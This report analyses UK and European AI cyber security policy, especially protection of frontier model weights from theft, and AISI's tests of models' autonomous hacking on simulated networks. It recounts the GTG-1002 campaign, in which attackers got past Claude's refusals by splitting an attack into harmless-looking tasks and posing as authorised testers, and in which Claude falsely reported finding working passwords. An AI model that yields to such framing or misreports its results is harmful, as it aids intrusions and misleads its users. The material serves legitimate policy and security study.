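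Most of the NCSC's discussion of AI security concerns the organisations that use AI systems. As companies connect AI to their data and equipment, attackers will almost certainly try to get in through the AI. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker overrides the owner's instructions to a model by typing in new ones or hiding them in a document the model will read. Attackers can also exploit flaws in the surrounding software or tamper with a component from a supplier. In each case, the NCSC was worried that the attacker would reach the wider systems connected to the AI.

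The sixth key judgement comes closer to addressing model theft. The NCSC was almost certain that insufficient cyber security would give capable state-linked attackers and criminals more opportunity to misuse AI in their operations. Read literally, this covers a group that steals a poorly guarded model and uses it to hack others, but the explanation that follows is about "compromised or insecure systems" and careless handling of data instead.

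The NCSC began its explanation by writing that "there is a risk" that developers rushing to offer a market-leading model or application would put an accelerated release schedule ahead of security. The phrase is not on the probability yardstick, so the warning could mean a chance of 10% or 90%. PHIA says one purpose of the yardstick is to stop analysts from using terms that imply a judgement without making it clear.

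The NCSC's press release of the same day, *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, gave a much stronger warning, that developers "will almost certainly prioritise" speed over sufficient security. The warning in the assessment gave no probability. The phrase "almost certainly" may come from the key judgement above that warning, or it may reflect the analysts' real view.

The press release recommended DSIT's voluntary Code and did not call for rules, which may seem surprising if the NCSC really thought it at least 95% likely that developers would neglect security. McFadden asked nothing of AI developers in his speech. He announced another £7 million for the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership between government, universities and companies, and said that a forthcoming bill would let ministers direct regulated organisations to strengthen their defences. Frontier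 developers were not among the organisations regulated at the time.

The NCSC listed the practices that would add to the threat:

- sending data with weak encryption, which lets attackers intercept or alter it;
- managing identities and storage poorly, which makes it easier to steal credentials such as passwords, particularly those that give privileged access or that people reuse on several systems;
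- collecting large amounts of data about users, which makes it easier to identify individuals and attack them.

The word "theft" appears only once in the assessment, in the item on credentials, and "weights" does not appear. But stolen credentials are one of the most obvious ways to steal a model. An intruder with the password of an engineer who can open the weight files may not need to exploit a flaw. Weak encryption could also expose weights as a developer moved them between data centres. A developer that improved its encryption and its handling of credentials would therefore make its weights safer, but the NCSC gave no reason to protect them better than other confidential data, such as payroll records.

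The assessment linked to the international guidelines of November 2023, which do warn about attackers acquiring model weights. Its own advice was that organisations using AI should keep up fundamental security practices and maintain current protection on their AI systems and everything those systems depend on. That is sound advice for a bank that uses a chatbot, but a frontier developer that expects a foreign intelligence service to target its models needs to know what further protection would be enough.

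### Does the NCSC's reasoning support protecting weights?

The argument for protecting weights according to capability has four steps. The NCSC stated the first outright, that AI strengthens attackers. It supplied much of the second, that limits on access determine who benefits, by describing the best capabilities as scarce and expecting criminals to put effort into getting round safeguards. It did not state the third, that stealing the weights removes those limits, or the fourth, that protection should therefore match what a model can do.

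The missing third step follows fairly easily from the NCSC's view that most groups lacked investment, training data and expertise. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the benefit of the developer's investment and training data, and a model that can find flaws by itself also replaces some of the expertise.

The NCSC had already named fine-tuning as a route to better zero-days. A group that wants to fine-tune a model without being watched needs a copy of the weights, because a developer that offers fine-tuning of a closed model as an online service can inspect the training examples and refuse the job. Such a group has to start from a published model unless it steals frontier weights, which could give it a stronger one.

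Stealing a frontier model would most benefit groups that know how to hack but cannot afford to train one. A company selling spyware to governments might have 50 expert staff and enough money to rent hardware, but not the hundreds of millions of pounds that training could cost. Novices could do little with the model's files, but they could get access to a stolen model through the criminal market in AI tools, so one theft might strengthen many attackers.

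The NCSC's expectations about open-source models weaken this case. If most groups were almost certain to use models that anyone could buy or download, most of the forecast increase in attacks would happen even if nobody stole a frontier model. Criminals who could get round a commercial model's safeguards would also have less reason to attempt a difficult theft. And the NCSC thought the release of capable open-source models "likely" made it easier to build similar models and specialised tools, so frontier models' weights might not stay scarce enough to be worth stealing. In January 2024 it had been slightly less confident, calling it a realistic possibility that data, expertise and money would matter less as better models spread.

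How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones, which the NCSC did not estimate. Suppose a stolen model could find ten usable zero-days a month that no open-weight model could find. The thief would find 120 before open-weight models caught up if that took a year, but only 30 if it took three months, so preventing the theft would be worth roughly four times as much in the first case. Even a three-month lead could be serious, because a zero-day remains useful until somebody else finds the flaw and users install the fix.

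The same reasoning could also justify limits on publishing such a model's weights. The NCSC did not propose any, and noted that open-source releases improve defence as well as attack.

A developer can keep a model's weights secure and still let defenders, such as software companies and hospitals, use the model through an online service. Strong protection for weights is therefore compatible with the NCSC's wish for more organisations to keep pace with AI, whereas withholding the model from everyone would leave defenders without it too.

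### What the public version may leave out

McFadden said he was "declassifying" the assessment, which implies that it was originally secret, but he did not say whether the published text was complete. A classified version might name states that have tried to steal model weights, or estimate what they would gain. The NCSC could also have warned frontier developers privately, since there are only a few of them. It was involved in the research on protecting weights that the government announced in January 2026, so it was working on the problem within nine months of the assessment, though this does not show that the forecast led to the work.

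There were good reasons to keep some of this secret, because a public account of how well developers guard their models would help thieves. But the NCSC would have revealed very little by saying that a stolen model could strengthen attackers, and DSIT had published something close to that in 2023. Without such a statement, hospitals and water companies could learn from the NCSC's forecast that they should install updates faster, but not that their safety might also depend on how well an AI company guarded its models.

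## April 2025 to 2026: from the UK code to a European standard

The standards body ETSI reworked DSIT's voluntary Code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and a European standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), repeats the Code's sentence on model weights word for word. A developer that follows it therefore has the same loosely worded duty to give confidential weights "proportionate" protection.

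### How the specification became a standard

ETSI is a not-for-profit organisation with over 900 members, including companies, universities and governments. When it announced the new standard, ETSI (2026) said it is one of three bodies that the EU officially recognises as European standards organisations. ETSI's committee on securing AI first met in December 2023, according to the slides *Polish presidency AI workshop* by the committee's chair, Cadzow (2025).

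The committee completed TS 104 223 on 15 April 2025, less than eleven weeks after DSIT published the Code. An ETSI committee can approve a technical specification itself, but a European standard also needs the approval of national standards bodies, which collect comments in their own countries and then vote. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes a consultation with the bodies of over 30 European countries. The process ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on the last day.

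The NCSC, which worked on the standard with DSIT, explained its aims in *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, an undated set of slides from about May 2025. It wanted countries to agree on minimum security requirements for AI, and planned the upgrade to a European standard to align the text with the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It also wrote that the AI industry supported the work because the requirements were "reasonable/proportionate". A minimum that suits dozens of countries and hundreds of organisations is unlikely to include strict rules that would affect only a few frontier developers.

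### What legal weight a standard has

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish EN 304 223 as a national standard or endorse it, and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. A technical specification creates no such obligation.

These deadlines apply to standards bodies, not companies. Estonia's edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), took effect on 31 December 2025 but gave Estonian AI companies no new legal duty. The deadline also did not require the British government to change the Code, because the Code is government guidance and not a national standard. Long, Blythe and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Sidley Austin, still described the Code as voluntary in their guide to British law in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

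A company has to follow a standard only if a law, a contract or a customer requires it. Since 4 March 2026, Australian law has required manufacturers and suppliers of consumer smart devices to meet security rules based on another ETSI standard, EN 303 645, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*. A government could do the same with EN 304 223, but companies would still only have to give model weights "proportionate" protection unless the law set a more exact requirement.

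A contract can have a similar effect. A hospital buying a chatbot could require the supplier to meet EN 304 223 and claim damages if it did not. ETSI recommends that organisations check whether their outside providers follow the standard. But customers have the least influence over the models that most need protection. If a developer trains a model that can find zero-days and uses it only in-house, that model has no customers, and a hospital buying the developer's chatbot would have little reason to ask about a model it has never heard of.

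### What ETSI changed

The table compares the three texts on the points that matter most here.

| Subject | The Code, January 2025 | TS 104 223, April 2025 | EN 304 223, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | "Proportionate protections" if the weights could be confidential | Same wording | Same wording |
| Roles under the EU AI Act | Not covered | Developers can be "providers"; System Operators can be "deployers", or providers if they change the system | Same as TS 104 223 |
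| Who counts as a System Operator | Organisations that deploy AI | Also organisations that maintain it | Same as TS 104 223 |
| DSIT's codes on software security and cyber governance | Readers should use them too | No mention | No mention |
| Guidance from other organisations | Pointers for readers | 21 documents that users need in order to apply the text | The same 21 documents, as optional reading |
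| How to check compliance | No method | No method | Refers to TS 104 216 |

ETSI added the AI Act roles when it turned the Code into a specification, before it upgraded the specification to a standard. The roles help a company work out which of its duties under the Act might overlap with the standard, but they add no duties. According to ETSI (2025), a Developer can be a provider when it puts a system into service or places it on the market. A company that keeps a dangerous model in its laboratory might not do either.

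The change to the list of outside documents could have affected the protection of model weights. In TS 104 223, ETSI listed 21 documents as "necessary for the application" of the specification. One was the NCSC's international guidelines of November 2023, which warn about attackers acquiring model weights and which ETSI cited under the principle on protecting assets. In EN 304 223, ETSI moved all 21 to a list of documents that are "not required for conformance", so a developer can now meet the standard without reading the NCSC's warning.

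In practice the loss is small. Nobody could easily have proved that they had applied all 21 documents, some of which describe one company's policies, and the NCSC's advice on weights was mostly to follow ordinary good practice.

Other details suggest that the committee edited the Code lightly. One definition in EN 304 223 still says that "the voluntary Code" places expectations on developers. ETSI also added a note to the requirement on sensitive data, just before the provision on weights. The note refers readers to the supply chain clause "for details on securing data", but that clause deals with software suppliers and poorly documented models and contains no such details.

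The specification has 72 provisions under its 13 principles, according to ETSI's April 2025 press release. Only one provision mentions weights, and neither the specification nor the European standard connects it to what a stolen model could do. The standard requires developers to analyse threats to their systems, but its examples of attacks specific to AI are tampering with training data and extracting information about that data from the model.

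### The guide and the conformance assessment

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), published in May, explains the specification and is based on the guide that Sotiropoulos wrote for DSIT. It is a technical report, which cannot contain requirements, and is 74 pages long, compared with 16 for the standard. Its section on weights lists the same risks as DSIT's version and, like that version, omits the use of a stolen model to attack other people.

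For protective measures, that section refers readers to the advice on sensitive data, where ETSI counts "model parameters", another term for weights, as sensitive. ETSI also suggests automatic alerts for unusual use of "proprietary model weights", so the advice is clearly not limited to training data. As in DSIT's version, the measures are only examples.

TS 104 216, on conformance assessment, should set out how to check whether a company has met the standard. ETSI cites it in EN 304 223 without a date or version number. In January 2026 it was still in development, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. It is absent from the July and August 2026 lists of new ETSI publications on a Moldovan standards website, standard.md's *ETSI iulie 2026* (2026) and *ETSI august 2026* (2026). ETSI may have published it in another month, but there is no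 firm evidence that it has.

Without a published method, an assessor would have to work from the wording of the provision. The assessor could easily establish that a closed model's weights could be confidential, and could then check whether the files are encrypted, compare the list of people who can open them with the list of those who need to, and trigger an alert to see whether anyone responds. Deciding whether the protections were proportionate would be difficult, because neither the standard nor the guide gives a measure.

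The assessor might judge a developer's controls against the developer's own threat analysis. Suppose two developers have identical models and controls, and the controls would stop a careless employee but not a foreign intelligence service. One developer lists foreign intelligence services as likely thieves in its analysis, and the other lists only commercial rivals. The assessor could fail the first and pass the second, even though both models are equally easy to steal and equally useful to a thief. TS 104 216 could prevent this by stating which attackers a developer's controls must stop, as RAND's security levels do.

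EN 304 223 also does not require an outside assessor. It recommends that security testing be done by independent testers, but a developer could assess its own protection of model weights and declare it proportionate.

ETSI set more exact requirements in TS 104 033, which the same committee published in June 2026 and which covers the security of the computing platforms that run AI in data centres. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) reports that the specification prohibits remote access to root-level accounts, which have full control of a machine. The specification also covers protecting models in storage, in transit and in use, with methods that include encryption and "hardware-bound decryption". If decryption is tied to particular hardware, a thief who copies the encrypted weights cannot decrypt them on another machine. The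 thief would have to copy the weights while they are decrypted, or run the model on the developer's own computers, where the developer might notice.

An assessor could test for these measures much more easily than for proportionate protection. But EN 304 223 predates TS 104 033 and does not refer to it, so a developer can meet the standard without taking these measures. Help Net Security also mentions no stricter requirements for more capable models. ETSI has planned another companion report, TR 104 159, which will apply the standard to generative AI and be more prescriptive where necessary. In January 2026, ETSI listed the report's subjects as deepfakes, false information, confidentiality and copyright, and did not include cyber attacks.

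### Does the standard support the EU AI Act?

A standard can carry legal weight in the EU without being compulsory. If the European Commission requests a standard to support a law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, the standard becomes a harmonised standard. Regulators then presume that a company meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. A company can comply in another way, but has to show that its method is good enough.

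EN 304 223 does not appear to have this status. The Estonian catalogue lists "None" under related directives or regulations, and the standard's title lacks the words "Harmonised Standard", which ETSI puts in the titles of standards that do, such as an August 2026 standard on cordless phones. ETSI claims only that EN 304 223 is "positioned to support" the AI Act's cyber security provisions, particularly for high-risk systems. It also notes that the standards that will underpin the Act come from a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, the other two European standards organisations.

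The Act's high-risk category is poorly suited to the problem of stolen weights. The Act mostly classifies a system as high-risk because of its use, for example in recruitment, not because its underlying model is good at hacking. It sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

ETSI based EN 304 223 on a voluntary British code and considered how the standard relates to the EU's AI Act. Its May 2025 report, TR 104 065, compares the Act with ETSI's own work to find gaps. Such a comparison may help a company plan, but it gives no legal protection. By contrast, some standards are published to support a specific EU law. The first for the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

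### Who has adopted the Code or the standard?

When DSIT published the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* in January 2025, it promised to update the Code and its guide to mirror ETSI's versions. A year later techUK expected the update "soon". On 19 May 2026 the Code's web page still included this promise and listed no changes since publication. The break-up of DSIT's responsibilities in July 2026 left it unclear which department was in charge of the Code.

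The delay does not affect the duty on weights, since the wording is identical. It matters more to an organisation that wants to prove it follows the Code, because ETSI is designing its assessment method for EN 304 223.

There is little evidence about how many companies follow the Code or the standard. In early 2025 the UK government's *AI cyber security* (2025) said that DSIT would encourage organisations in different sectors to adopt the requirements. In January 2026 DSIT was still looking to raise awareness of the standard and broaden its adoption, according to techUK. Neither techUK nor ETSI, in its May 2026 article promoting the standard, gave adoption figures or named a company that had adopted it, although a well-known adopter would have helped ETSI's case. DSIT's survey of 350 businesses took place before the Code existed, so it could not measure adoption.

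Frontier developers have at least influenced the text. The ETSI standard lists 21 outside documents, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (the company's policy on dangerous capabilities) and security guidance from Google and Amazon. These references don't show that the companies have adopted the standard.

A developer may also meet the provision on weights without adopting the standard. Anthropic's ASL-3 precautions would probably satisfy it, but Anthropic introduced them under its own policy. It is not established whether any frontier developer has committed to the Code or to EN 304 223. Even if one did, outsiders would learn little about the safety of its weights until assessors had an agreed way to check its compliance.

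## 2026: measured cyber capability and the government's warnings

A developer can meet both the Code and the European standard without finding out how good its model is at hacking. AISI has measured that ability since 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 models. In April 2026 a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network for the first time. By December two newer models had broken into a much better protected network. British officials issued increasingly urgent warnings during the year, but mostly to the organisations that attackers might target.

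### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Many of AISI's tests ask a model to find and exploit a single weakness. No model could do the expert-level versions before April 2025, and a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. But a real intruder has to chain dozens of actions across many machines, so AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from looking around to taking full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

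AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of its ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished three times out of ten. AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished six times. It also completed three of ten attempts at "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network centred on industrial control equipment, where the earlier version had got stuck among the ordinary office computers.

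Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed three times or fewer in about a quarter of such tests, and six times or more in about another quarter. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones could therefore be partly luck, although the newer version's success on Cooling Tower suggests a real improvement.

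The Last Ones is also an easy target. It has a route planted for the attacker to find, no defensive software and nobody monitoring it, and it does not penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

However, AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared that limit. A run of that length with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so an attacker could easily afford a longer one.

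### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also estimates a "time horizon" for each model from a set of shorter tasks. It rates each task by how long a human expert needs, then calculates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had an estimated time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. Three months later it revised the estimate, finding that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Over a year, a 16-minute time horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

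AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI did not know whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because the test was nearly too easy for them. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could hardly distinguish a model with a horizon of 15 hours from one with a horizon of 50.

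The estimates have other weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which makes models comparable over time but understates what they can do. Still, the February estimate changes little when any one model is left out, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's separate tests of software engineering imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

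### Zero Energy

By spring 2026, AISI had concluded that it could no longer tell the best models apart by testing them on undefended networks. It spent five months building a harder test network, called Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the design. The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and AISI did not deliberately build a route into it.

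Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separately administered groups of Windows computers, for a company's offices, IT managers and researchers. The defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators, and software on each computer that blocks malicious activity. The model starts on a machine connected to the network, without a login, and its goal is to recover a scrambled copy of the password for the research group's main administrator account.

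On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had solved this cybersecurity test in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run took five hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

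GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would do that less than one time in 20, so this result is much more certain than those from The Last Ones. The models also worked differently from earlier ones, forming theories about how the protected services behaved, testing those theories by experiment, and building or repairing their own tools.

A real company would still have had advantages that Zero Energy lacked. Nobody responded to alarms, and AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's set-up also let the models reach protected services directly, although AISI had intended them to break into the outer computers first.

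Even so, AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had not tried giving the models better tools, a larger budget or a human guide, any of which might have improved the results. The phrase describes the models' abilities, and they could still do worse against a real company with an alert security team.

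AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Someone who stole the weights could do the same, although OpenAI's ordinary customers cannot. The Zero Energy results therefore come closer than any other published results to measuring what a thief would gain from a current frontier model.

### What attackers have done

A model's success in a test does not show that criminals or spies can achieve the same results with it. They need access to the model, a way round its safeguards, and a target. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet GPT-5.5's release did not lead to a catastrophe.

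The clearest public case of a state using a frontier model this way is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and reported that November. Anthropic called the group behind it GTG-1002 and believed the Chinese state sponsored it. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. It got past the model's refusals by dividing the attack into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to do authorised security testing.

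Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to breaking in. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. This account comes from Anthropic, which had the logs and also sells Claude.

GTG-1002 used Claude through accounts rather than stealing its weights, so Anthropic could see what the group was doing and block it. Anthropic could not have done this if the group had been running a stolen copy.

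In the autumn of 2026, the NCSC described a less sophisticated kind of attack. Since September, it had recorded several break-ins in which attackers used AI tools for automated penetration testing, disrupting some victims' operations. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, says the rise in attacks coincided with the appearance of free tools such as Artex and Cairn. The attackers looked for systems exposed to the internet and tried lists of weak passwords. According to the NCSC, they were not exploiting new flaws or known flaws that the victims had failed to fix.

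The Jakarta Post reported that AI-assisted attacks also hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget identifies the British victim as the Department for Work and Pensions, some of whose online services were down for days. "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a well-translated email to a fully automated intrusion, so these cases provide little evidence of how much frontier models contributed.

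### Whom the government warned

The British response to Mythos Preview in April 2026 was aimed mainly at potential victims of cyber attacks. The government wrote an open letter to business leaders. AISI and the NCSC published a joint article for cyber defenders on using frontier AI and preparing for attackers who have it, and the NCSC also published advice on using AI models to find vulnerabilities. At CYBERUK, the NCSC's annual conference, its chief executive, Richard Horne, called such models warning shots but not yet a threat to national security. AISI itself recommended installing updates, controlling access, configuring systems securely and keeping good logs.

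In November the NCSC published its annual report and a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. The NCSC judged it highly likely that a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure would involve AI-powered malware by 2028. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* also reports the NCSC's view that Russia and China were highly likely to use AI more routinely in cyber operations by then.

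A single attack on one hospital could fulfil the ransomware judgement if "AI-powered" includes malware that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help, even if AI made no difference to the outcome. A judgement about how many attacks AI would add, or how much longer it would make them last, would have been harder to make but more useful to hospitals.

Horne blamed old technology more than new models. In a speech quoted in Head Topics' *UK Cyber Chief Warns of AI-Powered Attacks on Critical Infrastructure by 2028*, he said there was a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months, because AI could find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale, not because it had invented new kinds of attack. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, the accompanying announcement, called for urgent investment and blamed years of "tech on the cheap". RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks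 on UK Infrastructure* reports a forecast that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale.

The autumn break-ins support Horne's diagnosis, since weak passwords were enough to allow them. The Zero Energy network had few of the weaknesses he described, but two models still broke into it. Replacing old equipment would make a company much safer from Artex, but perhaps not from a stolen copy of GPT-6.2 Astra.

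Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, responded to those results on the day AISI published them. The summary of NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* says progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

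Haigh told organisations to fix flaws within hours, not days, take systems offline if they cannot maintain them, and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. A company that had based its planning on the NCSC's May 2025 forecast would therefore probably need to redo it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he acknowledged that only the urgency of the advice was new.

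The recommendations that Help Net Security and Infosecurity Magazine list are all for organisations defending their own networks. None is specific to model weights, and none involves developers increasing a model's protection when it becomes better at hacking. AISI's two articles, on Mythos Preview and on doubling times, do not mention model theft either, although AISI warned in the second that access to "controlled capabilities may diffuse over time".

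### How the forecasts have held up

The NCSC's January 2024 assessment covered the period to January 2026, so its forecasts can now be checked against what happened. Any judgement of the May 2025 forecasts is provisional because they run to 2027.

In January 2024 the NCSC was almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks. It dealt with 89 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports only 80 in the year to August 2026, although models improved faster than ever in those months. AI therefore cannot be the main influence on this count, and the earlier rise is weak evidence that AI was making attacks worse.

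The table scores eight of the main judgements.

| Judgement | Evidence up to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024: attacks almost certain to grow in volume and impact | Nationally significant incidents more than doubled in a year, then fell | Right about growth within the period; AI's part unproven |
| January 2024: more advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025 | The GTG-1002 campaign dates from September 2025 | Right, on the public evidence |
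| January 2024: highly likely that only attackers with good training data, expertise and money will make sophisticated use of AI | GTG-1002 had a state sponsor, but used a commercial model | Right about who, wrong about the need for data |
| January 2024: easier access for novices likely to add to ransomware | Studies of criminal forums give the idea of a lower skill barrier partial support at best | Unproven |
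| May 2025: the most significant development highly likely to be AI that finds and exploits flaws | Large gains in tests; the autumn 2026 break-ins relied on weak passwords and exposed systems | Right about models, not yet about reported attacks |
| May 2025: most groups almost certain to use commercial and open-source models | GTG-1002 used Claude, and other attackers used free AI tools | Right so far |
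| May 2025: fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 | Two models completed an attack alone in a simulation; AI agents broke into Hugging Face | Open, but the probability looks too low |
| May 2025: realistic possibility of more vulnerable critical systems by 2027 if defences lag | The NCSC now thinks AI-powered ransomware against infrastructure highly likely by 2028 | Open, but the probability looks too low |

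The third row matters most for model theft. In 2024 the NCSC assumed that a group would need its own store of exploits to train an AI for sophisticated attacks. GTG-1002 did not need to train one because Anthropic's model was already good enough. The group still lacked access to the model without interference, which stealing the weights would provide.

The judgement on automation is hard to score because nobody has agreed what counts as an advanced attack. The models in Zero Energy did everything themselves, but no defenders opposed them. The agents that hacked Hugging Face attacked a real organisation, but no hostile group had sent them. GTG-1002 was a real hostile operation, but it needed people to make the important decisions. A fully automated attack by a hostile group on a real, defended organisation would settle the question. With a year still to run, "unlikely" now seems too low a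 probability, though it may have been reasonable when the best models could not finish The Last Ones.

The two forecasts in the last row differ in scope and date. An infrastructure operator could suffer one AI-assisted ransomware attack without critical systems in general becoming more vulnerable, and 2028 allows more time than 2027. Still, the NCSC gave the 2027 outcome slightly less than an even chance, and it seems very unlikely to give the same estimate after Haigh's article.

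Other judgements cannot yet be scored. In May 2025 the NCSC also thought that keeping up with frontier AI would almost certainly be crucial to cyber resilience over the next decade, as UKAuthority's *NCSC sounds warning over AI threat to critical national infrastructure* reported. No result before the mid-2030s could refute that. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its 2026 annual review, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI would increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attackers. That is one step lower on the yardstick than its May 2025 rating of a similar claim, despite the additional evidence. The change may just be loose editing.

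When the NCSC was wrong, it had usually expected AI to be slower or harder to use than it turned out to be. AISI made the same kind of mistake about Zero Energy, even though it had better access to new models than almost anyone outside the companies that develop them. A developer that bases its security on today's forecasts should allow for the possibility that they underestimate AI again, particularly because defences against a state may take years to build.

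### How far behind are open-weight models?

A stolen model is worth less if the thief could soon download an equally capable one. In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how long open-weight models take to match closed models at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models from earlier months.

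On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The gap was larger on The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

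A third Chinese model, Kimi K3, came out the same month. Its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in British and American tests, the model completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview had first done so. On average it reached step 17, close to the result for the five-month-old Opus 4.6. The best American models averaged 28.5.

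Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never took control of the program, whereas the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. A lag in months can hide this kind of difference, because it does not show when, or whether, the next open-weight model will acquire the missing ability. AISI similarly cautioned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

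In December, Haigh used a lag of four to six months and expected open models with abilities like Astra's at some point in 2027. If so, a group that stole GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI released it in September 2026 would have had abilities unavailable in open models until January 2027 at the earliest. A thief who took the model before its release would also gain the weeks or months until that release, because AISI measures the lag from one public release to the next.

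### What a lead of a few months is worth

Such a short lead weakens the case for expensive protection. An intelligence agency might spend a year getting into a developer's network and several more weeks finding hardware and learning to run the model. If that setup takes six weeks, a four-month lead shrinks to about two and a half months.

Defenders will also face the same capability soon, whatever the developer does. A hospital unprepared for Astra-level attackers in January will be in danger from open-weight models later in the year. Money that a developer spends on guards and separate networks would only delay this, and the hospital might prefer that the money go toward replacing old computers.

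The postponement is still valuable. AISI describes the lag as "preparation time", in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model without safeguards. If someone steals the model in the first week, defenders lose most of that time, and the hospital would face the attacker before its software suppliers had fixed the flaws.

During a four-month lead, one copy of GPT-6.2 Astra could make about 190 attempts on networks like Zero Energy, one after another, at 15.4 hours a run. These would cost about $32,000 at OpenAI's prices, and a group with enough hardware could run many copies at once. Real networks would often be harder or easier to attack than the simulated one, but the lead would clearly last long enough for a large campaign. An intruder could also steal files or leave a hidden way back in during those months, and both would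 keep their value after an equally good open-weight model appeared.

The difference in ability matters as well as the lead in months. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model that is four months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long, and one that is seven months ahead about 2.8 times as long. The same lead in months means a larger difference in ability when progress is faster, and AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were ahead of the 4.7-month trend.

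A thief with lasting access to a developer's systems could also copy each new model as it finished training, and so stay months ahead of everyone who relied on downloadable models. Publishing the stolen weights would end that lead by giving every attacker the model at the same time.

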